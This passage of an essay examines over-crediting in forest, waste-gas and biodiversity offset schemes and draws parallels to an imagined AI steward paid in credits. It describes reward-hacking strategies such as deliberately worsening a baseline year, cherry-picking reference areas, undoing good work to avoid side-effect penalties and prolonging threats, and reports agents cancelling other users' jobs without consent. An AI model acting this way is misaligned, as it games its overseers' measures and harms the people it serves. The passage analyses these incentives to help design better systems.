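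By coincidence, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found almost exactly that share in real projects in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*. They used synthetic controls to evaluate 52 projects in 12 countries, and estimated that avoided deforestation supported 13.2% of the tradable credits. Only 19% of the projects met their reported emissions targets. A press release from iDiv, a German research centre where one of the authors works, repeats the 13.2% but also says, without explaining the difference, that about 35 million of 228 million credits were probably real, which would be 15.4%. The 13.2% is the better figure to use because it appears in the paper's abstract, though either one means that roughly one credit in seven was real.

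Many of the projects in that study probably did some good. According to iDiv, 21 of the 66 units that made up the projects had significantly less deforestation than their controls, while 11 had more. Eos, a science magazine, reports that one site in the Brazilian Amazon cut its deforestation rate by as much as 99%.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It combines six evaluations covering 44 projects, which made up 45% of the REDD+ projects that had produced credits by 2020. Together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support (confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Yet 36 of the 44 appear to have slowed deforestation, and three of them, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, achieved more than they had claimed.

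The typical project did less badly than the total suggests. Among projects with some estimated benefit, the average ratio of claimed to estimated avoided deforestation was 4.1. Much of the excess came from the nine biggest issuers, and without them the overall ratio falls to about 4.0. Julia Jones, a co-author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects".

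Thirty-six of the 44 projects, or about four in five, appeared to slow deforestation, but only 12 of those reductions were statistically significant. If none of the projects had any effect and the errors were random, about half would appear to have slowed deforestation, far fewer than 36. The projects therefore probably helped as a group, though we can't be sure which ones did.

### Why the forecasts were too high

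Developers' reference areas tended to be easier to reach than the projects. At one project in Peru, the reference area began just outside the project boundary, but the average journey to the nearest health facility took 13.8 hours from the reference area and 25.5 hours from the project. At the start, forest covered 78% of the reference area and 95% of the project. Swinfield and colleagues found the same pattern across the 17 projects for which they could reconstruct a map of the reference area. Remote, intact forest is usually at less risk of being cleared, so these choices would tend to inflate the baseline.

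The team then took its own estimate of avoided deforestation for those 17 projects and replaced the parts of the calculation one at a time with the developers' versions to see how much each contributed.

| Ingredients used | Median avoided deforestation (% of forest a year) |
|---|---|
| Matched controls and independent satellite maps | 0.18 |
| Developers' figures for loss inside the projects | 0.20 |
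| Developers' reference areas in place of matched controls | 0.64 |
| Reference-area losses adjusted to the developers' maps | 0.35 |
| Developers' final forecasts | 0.95 |

The largest increase comes in the last step, when the developers' models use past losses in the reference area to predict losses in the project. The second largest comes from the choice of reference area. Most of these effects were not statistically significant in such a small group, and the team attributed any increase that the other steps couldn't explain to modelling.

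The team measured loss in the reference areas before the projects began, but in the matched controls while the projects were running. Some of the increase from 0.20 to 0.64 could therefore reflect a general fall in deforestation, as in Brazil, rather than a biased choice of place. The study shows that the baselines were too high, but it can't clearly distinguish honest forecasts that failed from favourable choices.

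Developers had room to make favourable choices. Verra offered four methodologies for these projects. Two required the pressures on the reference area to fall within 10% of the range found in the project, another allowed 20%, and one set no such requirement. The three that set a limit also let developers choose how to make the forecast. Swinfield and colleagues cite earlier research showing that developers tended to select methods that gave higher estimates. They also found that, for four projects, one of the approved methodologies would have produced figures close to the independent ones.

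Estimates of the carbon in each hectare can add another error. Probst and colleagues cite a study of 12 projects in which developers' estimates were 23% to 30% higher than values from the scientific literature. Probst and colleagues did not include this error in their calculations, so their estimate that 25% of avoided-deforestation credits were real may be too high.

### Verra's objections

In January 2023 the *Guardian* reported that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless, relying on the two studies by West and colleagues and the one by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues. Verra responded with a technical review that called both West studies "patently unreliable" and the Guizar-Coutiño study moderately reliable.

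Verra's main objection was that the synthetic controls ignored local causes of deforestation, such as farming practices, access to markets and the type of forest. If developers set up projects where these pressures are unusually strong, comparing them with places where the pressures are weaker makes the projects look less effective than they were. Verra also objected that each synthetic control used only one to nine places, and that the satellite data were too coarse or unsuitable. It separately criticized the newspaper for comparing some of the results with developers' early predictions instead of the credits Verra issued.

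The complaint about the newspaper was fair, but it doesn't apply to Swinfield and colleagues, who used the figures that earned the credits. They also tested whether global satellite maps miss deforestation that developers' own maps detect. In 36 project areas, the global map they tested showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, while the developers' maps showed 0.17%. With a narrower definition of deforestation, the two were about equal. They did not test the datasets that Verra had criticised in West's work, and developers had not published the figures needed to repeat the test in the reference areas.

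Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, addressed the objection about local pressures with an idea from the dispute over smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a genetic trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues asked how strong such a hidden cause would have to be, rather than whether it existed. Since smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer, they replied, the trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain the whole difference.

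For the 23 forest projects where the team could compare its estimates with developers' claims, the combined claims were 3.9 times too high. The team asked how strongly an unmeasured local pressure would have to affect both deforestation and the location of projects to change its findings. It used travel time to the nearest town, the strongest influence it could measure, as a yardstick.

| Strength of an imagined hidden influence | Projects still over-credited, out of 23 |
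|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| As strong as travel time | 13 |
| Twice as strong | 8 |
| Three times as strong | 6 |

So a hidden pressure could account for some of the apparent over-crediting, particularly where the gap was small. To explain most of it, the pressure would have to be at least twice as influential as remoteness, and the team knows of no such factor in REDD+ research. This largely answers Verra's objection for the projects as a group, although any one project may still have faced an unusual local threat.

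Verra was more convincing when it pointed out that the studies often disagree about individual projects. By its count, West and colleagues' 2020 study and Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues' 2022 study agreed on only five of the 12 Brazilian projects they both covered. The 2022 study and a draft of West's 2023 study agreed on three of the ten projects they shared elsewhere. Verra's count exaggerates the disagreement because it compares yes-or-no answers, and a project with almost no effect can easily come out slightly positive in one study and slightly negative in another. But Probst and colleagues found that the sizes of the estimates were also only moderately correlated.

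The six evaluations that Swinfield and colleagues combined are not fully independent of one another. Members of the research groups behind five of them co-wrote the synthesis, and several use the same satellite data. Averaging would not remove an error common to all six. However, Tang's study came from a separate team, and its 13.2% implies over-crediting of between seven and eight times, well within Swinfield's range.

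### Making waste in order to destroy it

Credits for destroying industrial waste gases gave clearer evidence that sellers changed their own conduct. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and under the Kyoto rules each tonne of it counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2. A plant that burned the gas instead of releasing it could earn many credits at little cost. Hardly any plant would have paid to burn the gas without credits or a legal requirement, so the projects were probably additional.

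The weakness was that the baseline depended on how much waste gas the plant produced. A hypothetical plant makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year. If waste gas amounts to 2% of output, the plant can burn 200 tonnes and earn 2.34 million credits. If its managers run the process less carefully and let the share rise to 3%, it can burn 300 tonnes and earn 3.51 million. An inspector would find that the plant had destroyed all 300 tonnes, but the extra 100 tonnes would never have existed without the credits, and buyers can now emit another 1.17 million tonnes of CO2.

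The CDM's rules limited how much gas a plant could claim credits for, and those limits made the behaviour visible. *Perverse Incentives Under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) examined 19 HFC-23 projects. As Probst and colleagues recount, two of the plants produced less waste gas during periods when they could not claim credits. Evidently, both plants were able to run with less waste.

Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found a more abrupt change in Russia, at plants that earned credits under Joint Implementation for destroying HFC-23 or SF6, another very powerful greenhouse gas. The plants' waste gas production jumped as soon as producing more of it began to earn more credits. At the SF6 projects, it reached up to 85 times the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's standard value.

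For these projects, Probst and colleagues calculated the share of credits that were real by dividing the waste gas a plant would probably have produced without crediting by the amount it did produce. Their estimate of 68% for HFC-23 implies that the plants made about one and a half times as much gas as they otherwise would have, and the 16% for SF6 implies about six times as much. These figures come from only a handful of plants, and the amounts without crediting are estimated from past output, periods without credits and standard values. Even so, the timing of the increases is hard to explain except as a response to crediting.

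HFC-23 destruction still has the best record of any project type in that review, because most of the gas was an unavoidable by-product and burning it did reduce emissions. The CDM's board eventually tightened the rules, but most plants never used the new rules because little demand was left for their credits.

### When a steward can affect its own baseline

An operator could avoid forecasts by rewarding a steward for improving on its own first year, but the steward could then earn more by doing badly in that year. Suppose the reserve loses 50 hectares a year with ordinary patrols. If the steward keeps its rangers at base for the first year, the loss might rise to 90 hectares. If it then resumes ordinary patrols, it shows an improvement of 40 hectares, worth 16,000 credits, every year after that. A steward that patrolled properly from the first day would show no improvement and earn nothing.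 As with choosing easy cases, a steward could learn this without intending to cheat, because training runs that happened to start with a bad year would score higher.

A steward could also find favourable choices with little effort. Suppose there are 100 possible reference areas, all easy to defend, whose losses follow a bell curve with an average of 70 hectares a year and a standard deviation of 20. The highest loss will typically be around 120 hectares. A steward that tests every area and submits the one with the highest loss would earn the reserve about 28,000 credits instead of 8,000, and every number in its report would be correct.

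Matched controls chosen by someone else would remove both opportunities, as long as the steward couldn't affect the control forests.

### Baselines for penalties on side effects

AI researchers also need baselines when they want an agent to avoid unwanted side effects. Nobody can list everything that a steward shouldn't damage, so one approach is to penalise it for changing the world more than necessary:

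score at step t = reward − λ × d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the actual state of the world, bₜ is a baseline state, d measures how different they are, and λ scales the penalty. The resulting behaviour depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

A starting-state baseline sets bₜ to the state of the world before the agent began. It penalises every later change, including those the agent didn't cause. If villagers legally clear five hectares for a school, the steward can improve its score by stopping them.

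An inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. Carbon credits are supposed to use the same counterfactual, and under it the steward isn't penalized for the school. But it can make an agent undo its own good work. Suppose a steward earns 100 points for putting out a fire that would have burned 30 hectares, and loses two points a year for each hectare that differs from the baseline. Those 30 hectares are burned in the baseline, so the steward loses 60 points a year as long as the trees stand. It can end the penalty by burning them down after collecting its reward.

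Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, call this behaviour offsetting, a different use of the word from the one in carbon markets. They demonstrated it in a simple simulation where an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. With an inaction baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. In another simulation, a belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent with a starting-state baseline took the sushi away, because letting the person eat it would have counted as a change.

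A stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems in these examples. It assumes that the agent acted as it actually did up to the previous step and then does nothing. The steward in the fire example loses 60 points once, when it puts out the fire, and keeps 40. After that, the baseline includes living trees, so burning them would count as a new change.

| Baseline | What it compares the world with | Behaviour it can encourage |
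|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent began | Preventing changes made by other people or by nature |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing a benefit after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had paused at the latest step | Leaving earlier damage unrepaired |

The last problem arises because a stepwise baseline soon includes whatever the agent has done. Suppose the steward opens a gate on a forest track to let a fire crew through. At the next step, the baseline already has an open gate. The steward gains nothing by closing it, even if illegal loggers will use the track next week, and a penalty that counts every kind of change would penalize it for doing so. Designers can reduce the problem by comparing predicted futures instead of present states, so that the steward is penalized for the future logging when it opens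 the gate, but this works only if its predictions include the loggers.

A seller of credits gains when the baseline looks worse than it really is, because credits reward improvement over it. An agent penalized for departing from the baseline has the opposite incentive, because it gains when the baseline looks like whatever it plans to do. A steward that intends to drain a wetland, for instance, would benefit from a forecast that the wetland was about to dry up anyway.

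### Rewards that last as long as the problem

Even with an accurate baseline, a steward that is rewarded every year for holding off a threat may earn more if the threat never goes away. Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, came across a version of this in a simplified model of the world's climate and economy. The model tracks carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Each simulated year, an agent can slow economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, do both, or do neither.

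The agent's yearly reward grew with its distance from danger limits, such as too much carbon or too little output. The simulation and the rewards ended if the world crossed a limit, if time ran out, or if the world reached a sustainable target state with no excess carbon. In some runs the researchers added a rival agent that earned rewards for increasing carbon. They found that, if future rewards counted as much as present ones, the first agent could earn more by slowing its rival down indefinitely than by reaching the target.

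Suppose, for example, that an agent that heads straight for the target earns 1 point a year for 50 years, or 50 points in total. An agent that holds its rival off without winning might earn half a point a year for 500 years, or 250 points. The researchers dealt with this by discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. If each year's reward counts for 10% less than the year before, heading for the target is worth about 10 points and holding off the rival about 5.

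Discounting works here only because progress towards the target earns more reward per year than delay. If both earned 1 point a year, delay would still score slightly higher at any discount rate, because it adds more years of positive reward. The researchers mention the problem briefly and don't report how often agents behaved this way, so their account is better evidence that the incentive can arise than of how common it is.

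The invented reserve has the same flaw, even though its baseline of 70 hectares is accurate. Suppose the steward persuades the provincial government to enforce its forest laws everywhere, and losses in the matched forest fall from 70 hectares to 50. The reserve still loses 50 hectares, so its credits drop from 8,000 to zero in the year the steward does the most good.

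## Leakage and reversal, when harm moves elsewhere or is postponed

Even an accurate baseline covers only the forest inside the reserve and the years reported, so a project can earn credits for preventing harm that it has only moved elsewhere (leakage) or delayed (reversal).

Compared with similar unprotected forest, the invented reserve saves 20 hectares a year, which justifies 8,000 credits. Suppose the farmers it keeps out clear 8 hectares in the next valley instead, 40% of the clearing it prevented. The net saving is then 12 hectares, and if the forest in that valley also holds 400 tonnes per hectare, only 12 × 400 = 4,800 credits are justified. A registry that made the same 40% deduction but kept the developer's baseline would still issue 36,000 credits, because deducting for leakage doesn't correct the baseline's forecast of how much forest would be cleared without the reserve.

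### Activity leakage and market leakage

Activity leakage occurs when the people a project affects move the same activity somewhere else, as when farmers move to the next valley. Developers can look for it by monitoring a belt of land around the project. Market leakage is harder to see because other people cause it, perhaps in another country. When a project protects a forest that used to supply timber, buyers still want timber, so the price rises slightly and owners of other forests cut more.

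Supply and demand determine how much more. When a project takes timber off the market, the price rises until extra cutting elsewhere and lower purchases together make up the difference. For a project that is small compared with the market:

share replaced elsewhere = s / (s + d)

Here s is the percentage by which other producers raise their output when the price rises by 1%, and d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If s is 0.8 and d is 0.2, other producers replace 80% of the missing timber. The formula doesn't include the project's size, so a small reserve displaces as large a share of its timber as a big one, even though its effect on the price is far too small to detect.

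*Time to fix the biodiversity leak* (Balmford, Ball and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the US government's restrictions on logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest. The research found that annual harvests there fell by about 2.1 billion board feet, a measure of timber volume, and that softwood harvests elsewhere in North America rose by 1.7 billion in response. Other forests therefore replaced about 81% of the lost timber.

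### What projects deduct

Developers rarely deduct anything close to that. Atmadja, Duchelle and colleagues (2022), in *How do REDD+ projects contribute to the goals of the Paris Agreement?*, examined 86 forest projects in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru. Twenty-nine deducted nothing for leakage, 28 deducted a median of 6%, and the other 29 gave no figure. Only 13 planned to count anything beyond activity leakage. According to Carbon Market Watch's *Error log* (2023), developers in a sample of REDD+ projects used flexibility in the rules to deduct only 4.4% on average, although their methodologies prescribed between 10% and 70%.

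Romm and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which estimates of market leakage were typically above 70% and could exceed 100%. The comparison is loose because a project that keeps out subsistence farmers may hardly affect any market. But 29 deductions of zero for leakage are still hard to defend, because those farmers need somewhere else to grow food.

California's forest programme deals mainly with commercial timber, so market leakage matters more there. If owners harvest less than their baseline, the state deducts 20% of the difference. Romm and colleagues say published studies support a rate of 80% or higher. The timing of the deduction widens the gap. In a simplified case, a baseline assumes that the owner would have logged heavily at once and released a million tonnes. The owner can receive credits for nearly all of it in the first year, while the state spreads the 20% deduction over a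 century, at 2,000 tonnes a year. If 80% of the logging moves elsewhere immediately, only 200,000 of the credits represent avoided emissions.

Haya (2019), in *The California Air Resources Board's US Forest offset protocol underestimates leakage*, applied this criticism to 36 projects and estimated that 82% of their credits, about 80 million tonnes, probably did not represent real reductions. REDD-Monitor (2019) reported that an official at the Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, called the analysis an "apples-to-oranges comparison". Brian Murray, an economist who co-wrote the Pacific Northwest study, told state legislators in a 2019 letter that Haya had misinterpreted his research. The 82% estimate is therefore contested, but the objection to the timing doesn't depend on Murray's work.

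A newer study suggests that the carbon lost elsewhere may be much smaller than the timber cut elsewhere. In *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry*, Daigneault, Sohngen and colleagues (2025) used a model of the world timber market and found that harvests almost always shift to other forests. But some projects lead to more carbon elsewhere, because higher timber prices can encourage other owners to invest in their forests. In preliminary results, Daigneault (2024) put carbon leakage at 15% to 35% where owners delay harvests and at −15% to −10% where they stop harvesting permanently. The negative figures mean that forests elsewhere gained carbon.

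So 80% of the timber could move while a smaller share of the carbon does, and a deduction based on timber alone could be too high. But the result depends on a model's predictions of how forest owners will behave over decades. The Nature Conservancy's *Forest Carbon Projects May Help More Than We Thought* lists Meta and other private donors among the study's funders. The study also concerns timber. Where people clear forest for crops, a higher crop price gives landowners elsewhere a reason to clear trees, so the tropical projects probably can't count on the same benefit.

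### Counting the whole economy

A leakage deduction corrects a project's own reduction for changes in emissions elsewhere. Globus-Harris and Karney compare two definitions of the reduction itself. Conventional accounting counts the emissions a project directly avoids, and aggregate accounting counts the change in emissions across the whole economy.

Their model has a fixed amount of capital, which can go into renewable energy, fossil energy or the final goods that people consume. An offset payment draws capital into renewables, so at least one of the other sectors must give some up. If renewable power replaces fossil power, emissions fall. How easily it does so depends on σ in this equation, where each term is a percentage change:

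renewable output − fossil output = σ × (fossil price − renewable price)

When σ is large, energy producers readily switch to whichever source has become cheaper. When σ is zero, they need renewable and fossil energy in fixed proportions, perhaps because wind farms need gas plants as backup. The right-hand side is then zero, and 1% more renewable energy brings 1% more fossil energy. Producing fewer final goods saves some emissions, but total emissions still rise if the extra fossil energy adds more than that. This could happen even if every wind farm were additional and generated exactly the power it reported.

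In the model, the government buys all the offsets, so the rise doesn't come from companies using credits to justify pollution. With plausible values for the US economy, Globus-Harris and Karney found that conventional accounting gave too many credits in a large set of cases and too few in others. The model doesn't estimate the error in any actual scheme, but it changes what an auditor would have to check, because inspecting a wind farm can't show whether there was an economy-wide reduction.

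### When displaced farming does more harm

Since a tonne of carbon counts the same everywhere, a carbon project does net harm only if more than 100% of its benefit leaks. Biodiversity projects can do net harm at a much lower rate, because some places have far more species to lose:

net gain = g − L × h

Here g is the gain from restoring a hectare of farmland, L is the share of its lost production that farmers replace elsewhere, and h is the harm from replacing all of that production. If h is five times g and L is 40%, the harm elsewhere is twice the local gain.

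Balmford and colleagues estimated how two hypothetical programmes, each restoring 1,000 square kilometres of farmland, would affect extinction risk. They assumed that other farms would replace all the lost crops. Restoring soy farms in Brazil would shift production mostly to less biodiverse countries. The local gains would be about five times the harm elsewhere, according to the University of Vermont, where two of the researchers work. In Britain, restoring land that grows wheat, barley and oilseed rape would increase imports, largely from more biodiverse countries. The harm abroad, 40% of it in Australia, would substantially exceed the gain in Britain.

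These calculations are simplified, and the harm would shrink in proportion if farmers replaced less of the crop. But they show that a standard percentage deduction is a poor fit for biodiversity, because replacing a lost tonne of wheat can do little harm or a great deal, depending on where someone else grows it.

Many conservation managers don't consider leakage. In preliminary results from a survey of 100 people running tropical projects, 37% said they had not heard of it, and fewer than half tried to limit it.

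### Buffer pools and Californian wildfires

Registries can't estimate reversals in the same way, because when they issue a credit, nobody knows whether the forest will burn in 40 years. Many projects don't check even for early losses. Romm and colleagues cite a review of 174 tree-planting organisations in which only 18% mentioned monitoring after planting and only eight discussed how many trees survived.

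California promises that the carbon behind each forest credit will stay stored for 100 years. To insure that promise, each project puts between 8.7% and 19.2% of its credits into a buffer pool. When fire, disease or another event outside the owner's control destroys credited trees, the regulator cancels one buffer credit for every tonne lost. Only 2% to 4% of a project's credits are set aside for fire. Even 4% can last a century only if fire destroys no more than 0.04% of the credited carbon a year on average.

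Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, checked whether projects' contributions to the pool were large enough. By January 2022, projects had contributed about 31 million credits, roughly 6 million of them to cover fire. Badgley and colleagues compared maps of projects and wildfires and found six projects with significant fires. Official reports for two of them put the loss at 1.1 million credits. For the other four, they estimated losses from satellite maps of tree deaths or, where no map existed, from similar fires.

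Fire losses totalled between 5.7 million and 6.8 million credits, so in less than ten years fires had used up 95% to 114% of the contributions meant to cover fire for a century. Sudden oak death alone could use up most or all of the reserve for disease and insects. Twenty projects held 14.2 million tonnes of carbon in tanoak, a tree the disease often kills. In the team's three scenarios, future tanoak deaths would use up 82%, 110% or 159% of that reserve.

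The fire ratings don't vary by region, so forest owners in upstate New York contribute on the same terms as those in the dry West. The ratings also don't account for the growing risk of fire as the climate warms. Owners of fire-prone forests therefore get insurance for less than their risk warrants, which gives them more reason to join.

Losses have since grown. *Nearly a third of California's forest offset buffer pool has gone up in smoke* (Badgley, 2023) put them at nearly 11 million credits, against 6.6 million set aside for fire. CarbonPlan (2024), the research group where Badgley works, found that the regulator's own reports then showed the pool shrinking for two quarters in a row, by more than 3.4 million credits in one of them. *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem* (Badgley, 2025) estimated that fires had consumed almost 40% of the pool by September 2025.

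The official balance was then 28.3 million credits, but it omitted losses from a 2020 fire that would have reduced it by about 10%. In July 2026, two more enrolled forests were burning. In *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*, Badgley (2026) expected one fire to remove over 500,000 credits from the pool, about 2% of what remained, and the other to remove at least as many.

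Badgley and Cullenward (2022), in *California forest carbon buffer pool update*, called the pool "effectively insolvent". That is a forecast, since the pool still has millions of credits and the regulator can use any of them for any loss. New projects keep adding credits, but they also add trees that could burn, and every credit used to cover fire losses leaves one fewer for losses from drought or landowner bankruptcy. A state law requires the regulator to report on offsets by the end of December 2026 and to update its rulebooks by January 2029, according to Pacific Forest Trust's *Improving CARB Offset Protocols* (2026). The regulator has also proposed changes to its reversal rules, and Anew, a project developer, has asked it to postpone them.

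Voluntary biodiversity credits often avoid such long promises. Many of the credits reviewed in *What is a unit of nature?* (Wauchope, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2024) cover a single year. That is reasonable if the buyer claims only to have paid for a year of protection, but a one-year credit can't make up for a meadow that a developer has permanently built over.

### Stewards with boundaries and end dates

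An AI steward scored only on what happens inside a boundary, or before a certain date, has no reason to avoid harm outside that boundary or after that date. Suppose the steward of the invented reserve can spend its whole budget on patrols or use part of it to help nearby farmers grow more on the land they have. The Gola Rainforest Project in Sierra Leone gives farmers this kind of support, and Balmford and colleagues cite it as an example of slowing deforestation while limiting leakage.

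| Plan | Clearing prevented inside | Clearing displaced | Credits without a leakage deduction | Real credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols only | 20 hectares | 8 hectares | 8,000 | 4,800 |
| Patrols and farm support | 16 hectares | 1 hectare | 6,400 | 6,000 |

The steward would choose the patrols-only plan, although the other plan saves more forest. A flat 40% deduction wouldn't change the choice, since it would reduce both scores by the same proportion.

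End dates cause a similar problem. Suppose that maintaining firebreaks would prevent a fire from burning 1,000 hectares in year 15, but takes rangers away from patrols, so two more hectares of forest are lost each year. A steward with a ten-year contract scores better by neglecting the firebreaks. Pacific Forest Trust has a related complaint about California's programme, that managing land only for carbon can make it less resilient to fire.

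A longer contract helps only if the later years carry enough weight. Discounting future rewards by 10% a year can stop an agent from prolonging a threat, but at that rate losing 1,000 hectares to fire in 60 years counts about as much as losing two hectares today. An operator who adjusts the rate to solve one of these problems can easily make the other worse.

### Separate agents sharing a resource

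An agent can also have a boundary around the person it serves. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five AI models in 77 scenarios where several users' requests competed for something they shared. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent served everyone. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models.

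| Shared resource | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

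In a fourth setting, which involved group food orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinators met this request about twice as often as the teams did.

Selfishness explains little of this. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had almost always been sent the relevant request, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. GPT and Qwen models did often cancel or shrink other users' jobs without consent, but the group usually scored higher when this happened.

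The coordinator had all the information in one place as well as responsibility for everyone, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of narrow objectives. Paliskara and colleagues' attempted fixes are more informative. In the computing task, they added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to maximise the total value of the work. With four or eight users, the Claude teams then did better than the coordinator. At the clinic, each agent still served one patient, but clearer booking instructions raised Opus 5's success across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Separate stewards for neighbouring reserves might therefore share a fire crew badly by default, but good procedures could prevent much of the damage.

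Agents can also waste a shared resource by all making the same choice. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had one job to place, either in an option with room for six jobs or in one with room for two. When copies of one model saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger option in all 24 trials, so they completed six jobs per trial when eight were possible.

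### The cost of a wider boundary

Scoring the steward on a larger area can capture leakage, but it makes the steward's own effect harder to detect. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to the steward, annual losses vary by about 10 hectares in the reserve and by 500 in the surrounding province. The 20 hectares saved in the reserve are twice the normal variation and might be visible within a year. In the province, the net saving of 12 hectares would take about 7,000 years of data to stand out as clearly. Until then, the steward's score would depend almost entirely on rain, crop prices and government policy. The steward could also raise its score by interfering with other people's land, which it has no authority to manage.

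Pooling the results of many reserves makes their combined effect visible but weakens each steward's incentive. If 100 similar reserves pooled their results, their net saving of 1,200 hectares would exceed the province's normal variation in a single year, but the total would not show which stewards had contributed. If they shared the reward equally, each steward would receive only 1% of any value its own work added.

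Measuring leakage directly is often impractical, and Balmford and colleagues advise treating precise estimates with caution and concentrating on prevention. They suggest recording how much food or timber production a project gives up, which is much easier to observe than clearing in another country. If the 20 hectares would have grown 40 tonnes of maize and the steward helps nearby farmers grow 30 tonnes more on existing fields, only 10 tonnes still need to be replaced. This measure also needs checking, because a project that reports no lost production may have helped its neighbours make up the loss, or it may have protected forest that nobody was going to farm.

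## What a unit of biodiversity counts

Suppose the operator of the invented reserve wants its steward to protect wildlife as well as carbon, and needs a unit for rewarding the steward. Carbon already has one, because a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. Habitat is harder to count. Schwerdtner Manez and Clifton (2025) point out in *Biodiversity credits* that credits from a cloud forest in the Colombian Andes aren't directly comparable with credits from a Swedish forest. The two forests have different species, genes and habitats, so an extra hectare in Sweden does nothing for a frog that lives only in Colombia.

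Tonnes of carbon aren't perfectly interchangeable either. A tonne stored in a forest can burn, and the rate for converting tonnes of HFC-23 into tonnes of CO2 equivalent depends on how many years of warming the calculation includes. But once people agree on a conversion rate, they can add the tonnes up without losing much information about their effect on the climate.

Two things are commensurable if one scale can measure both. They are fungible if one can replace the other without losing anything important. Two paintings that sell for the same price are commensurable in money, but the owner of one may not accept the other in exchange. A market in biodiversity needs both a common scale and a rule about what can replace what. Wauchope and colleagues argue that people decide whether pieces of nature are fungible, and that ecology can't settle the question. For example, an isolated wood differs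 from a wood of the same size inside a larger forest, and a wood beside a town matters to people in ways that a remote one doesn't. China's national offset system lets any area of forest replace any other, while England's system is much stricter.

### How a scheme builds a unit

Nearly all the voluntary credits that Wauchope and colleagues reviewed represent a hectare of land, but the schemes differ in what they measure on it. Some use a yes-or-no test, such as whether anyone has cleared the forest or whether a sensitive species still lives there. These tests are cheap and easy to understand, but a forest can lose many of its animals to hunters without losing any trees. Other schemes combine several measurements in a "basket of metrics", an idea borrowed from the basket of goods that statisticians use to track inflation.

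To combine a count of birds with a count of plants, a scheme has to put them on the same scale. Most schemes divide each measurement by its value in a reference state, an estimate of what an undamaged ecosystem would contain. If an undamaged meadow would have 30 plant species and a survey finds 15, the meadow scores 0.5 for plants. The scheme then weights the scores and combines them. In one common design, a project earns one credit per hectare each time the combined score rises by one percentage point.

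In an invented example, a meadow is restored for five years. The number of plant species rises from 15 to 24 out of a possible 30 (a score of 0.5 rising to 0.8), and native plant cover rises from 60% to 80% of the ground (0.6 to 0.8). But the number of breeding pairs of birds falls from 8 to 4 out of a possible 20 (0.4 to 0.2).

| How the scheme combines the scores | Before | After | Credits per hectare |
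|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 0.50 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Average, with birds counting double | 0.475 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Middle score | 0.50 | 0.80 | 30 |
| Lowest score | 0.40 | 0.20 | None |

Better surveys can't settle which row is right, because that depends on how much we care about the birds. Many of the schemes weight every metric equally, which is also a value judgement. Most then take an average, a median or a sum, so a gain in one metric can make up for a loss in another. None of the meadow's three metrics measures how individual animals fare.

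Developers have even more choice in setting the reference state. Three extra plant species add 10 points if the undamaged meadow would have 30 species, and 15 points if it would have 20. A developer can estimate that species count from intact sites nearby, historical records, models or expert opinion, and these may give different answers. Climate change may also make the old state unachievable. Wauchope and colleagues warn that a developer can inflate the gains by choosing a low target.

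Chance can also generate credits. Butterfly numbers, for instance, vary so much from year to year that researchers need long records to detect a trend. After each round of credits, restoration schemes usually take the latest score as the new baseline. Suppose a 100-hectare site's score alternates between 50 and 60 points only because of the weather. The site would earn 1,000 credits every time the score rose, unless the scheme cancelled credits when the score fell. Only a few schemes had any rule for such fluctuations.

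Researchers compared satellite records of forest carbon projects with those of similar land elsewhere and found that the projects' baselines were inflated. Satellites cannot count beetles or orchids, and surveying them on extra sites is expensive. Few biodiversity schemes use control sites, and those few measure them only once. None of the schemes in the review deducts for leakage beyond the local area. Over-crediting of biodiversity could therefore go unnoticed for much longer than over-crediting of carbon did.

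### England's biodiversity metric

England's government has chosen a simpler unit. Developers must show the 10% gain that the law requires in biodiversity units, using a formula that Defra's *Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), last updated in June 2026, explains. Defra is the environment department. For land measured by area, the basic calculation is:

units = area in hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

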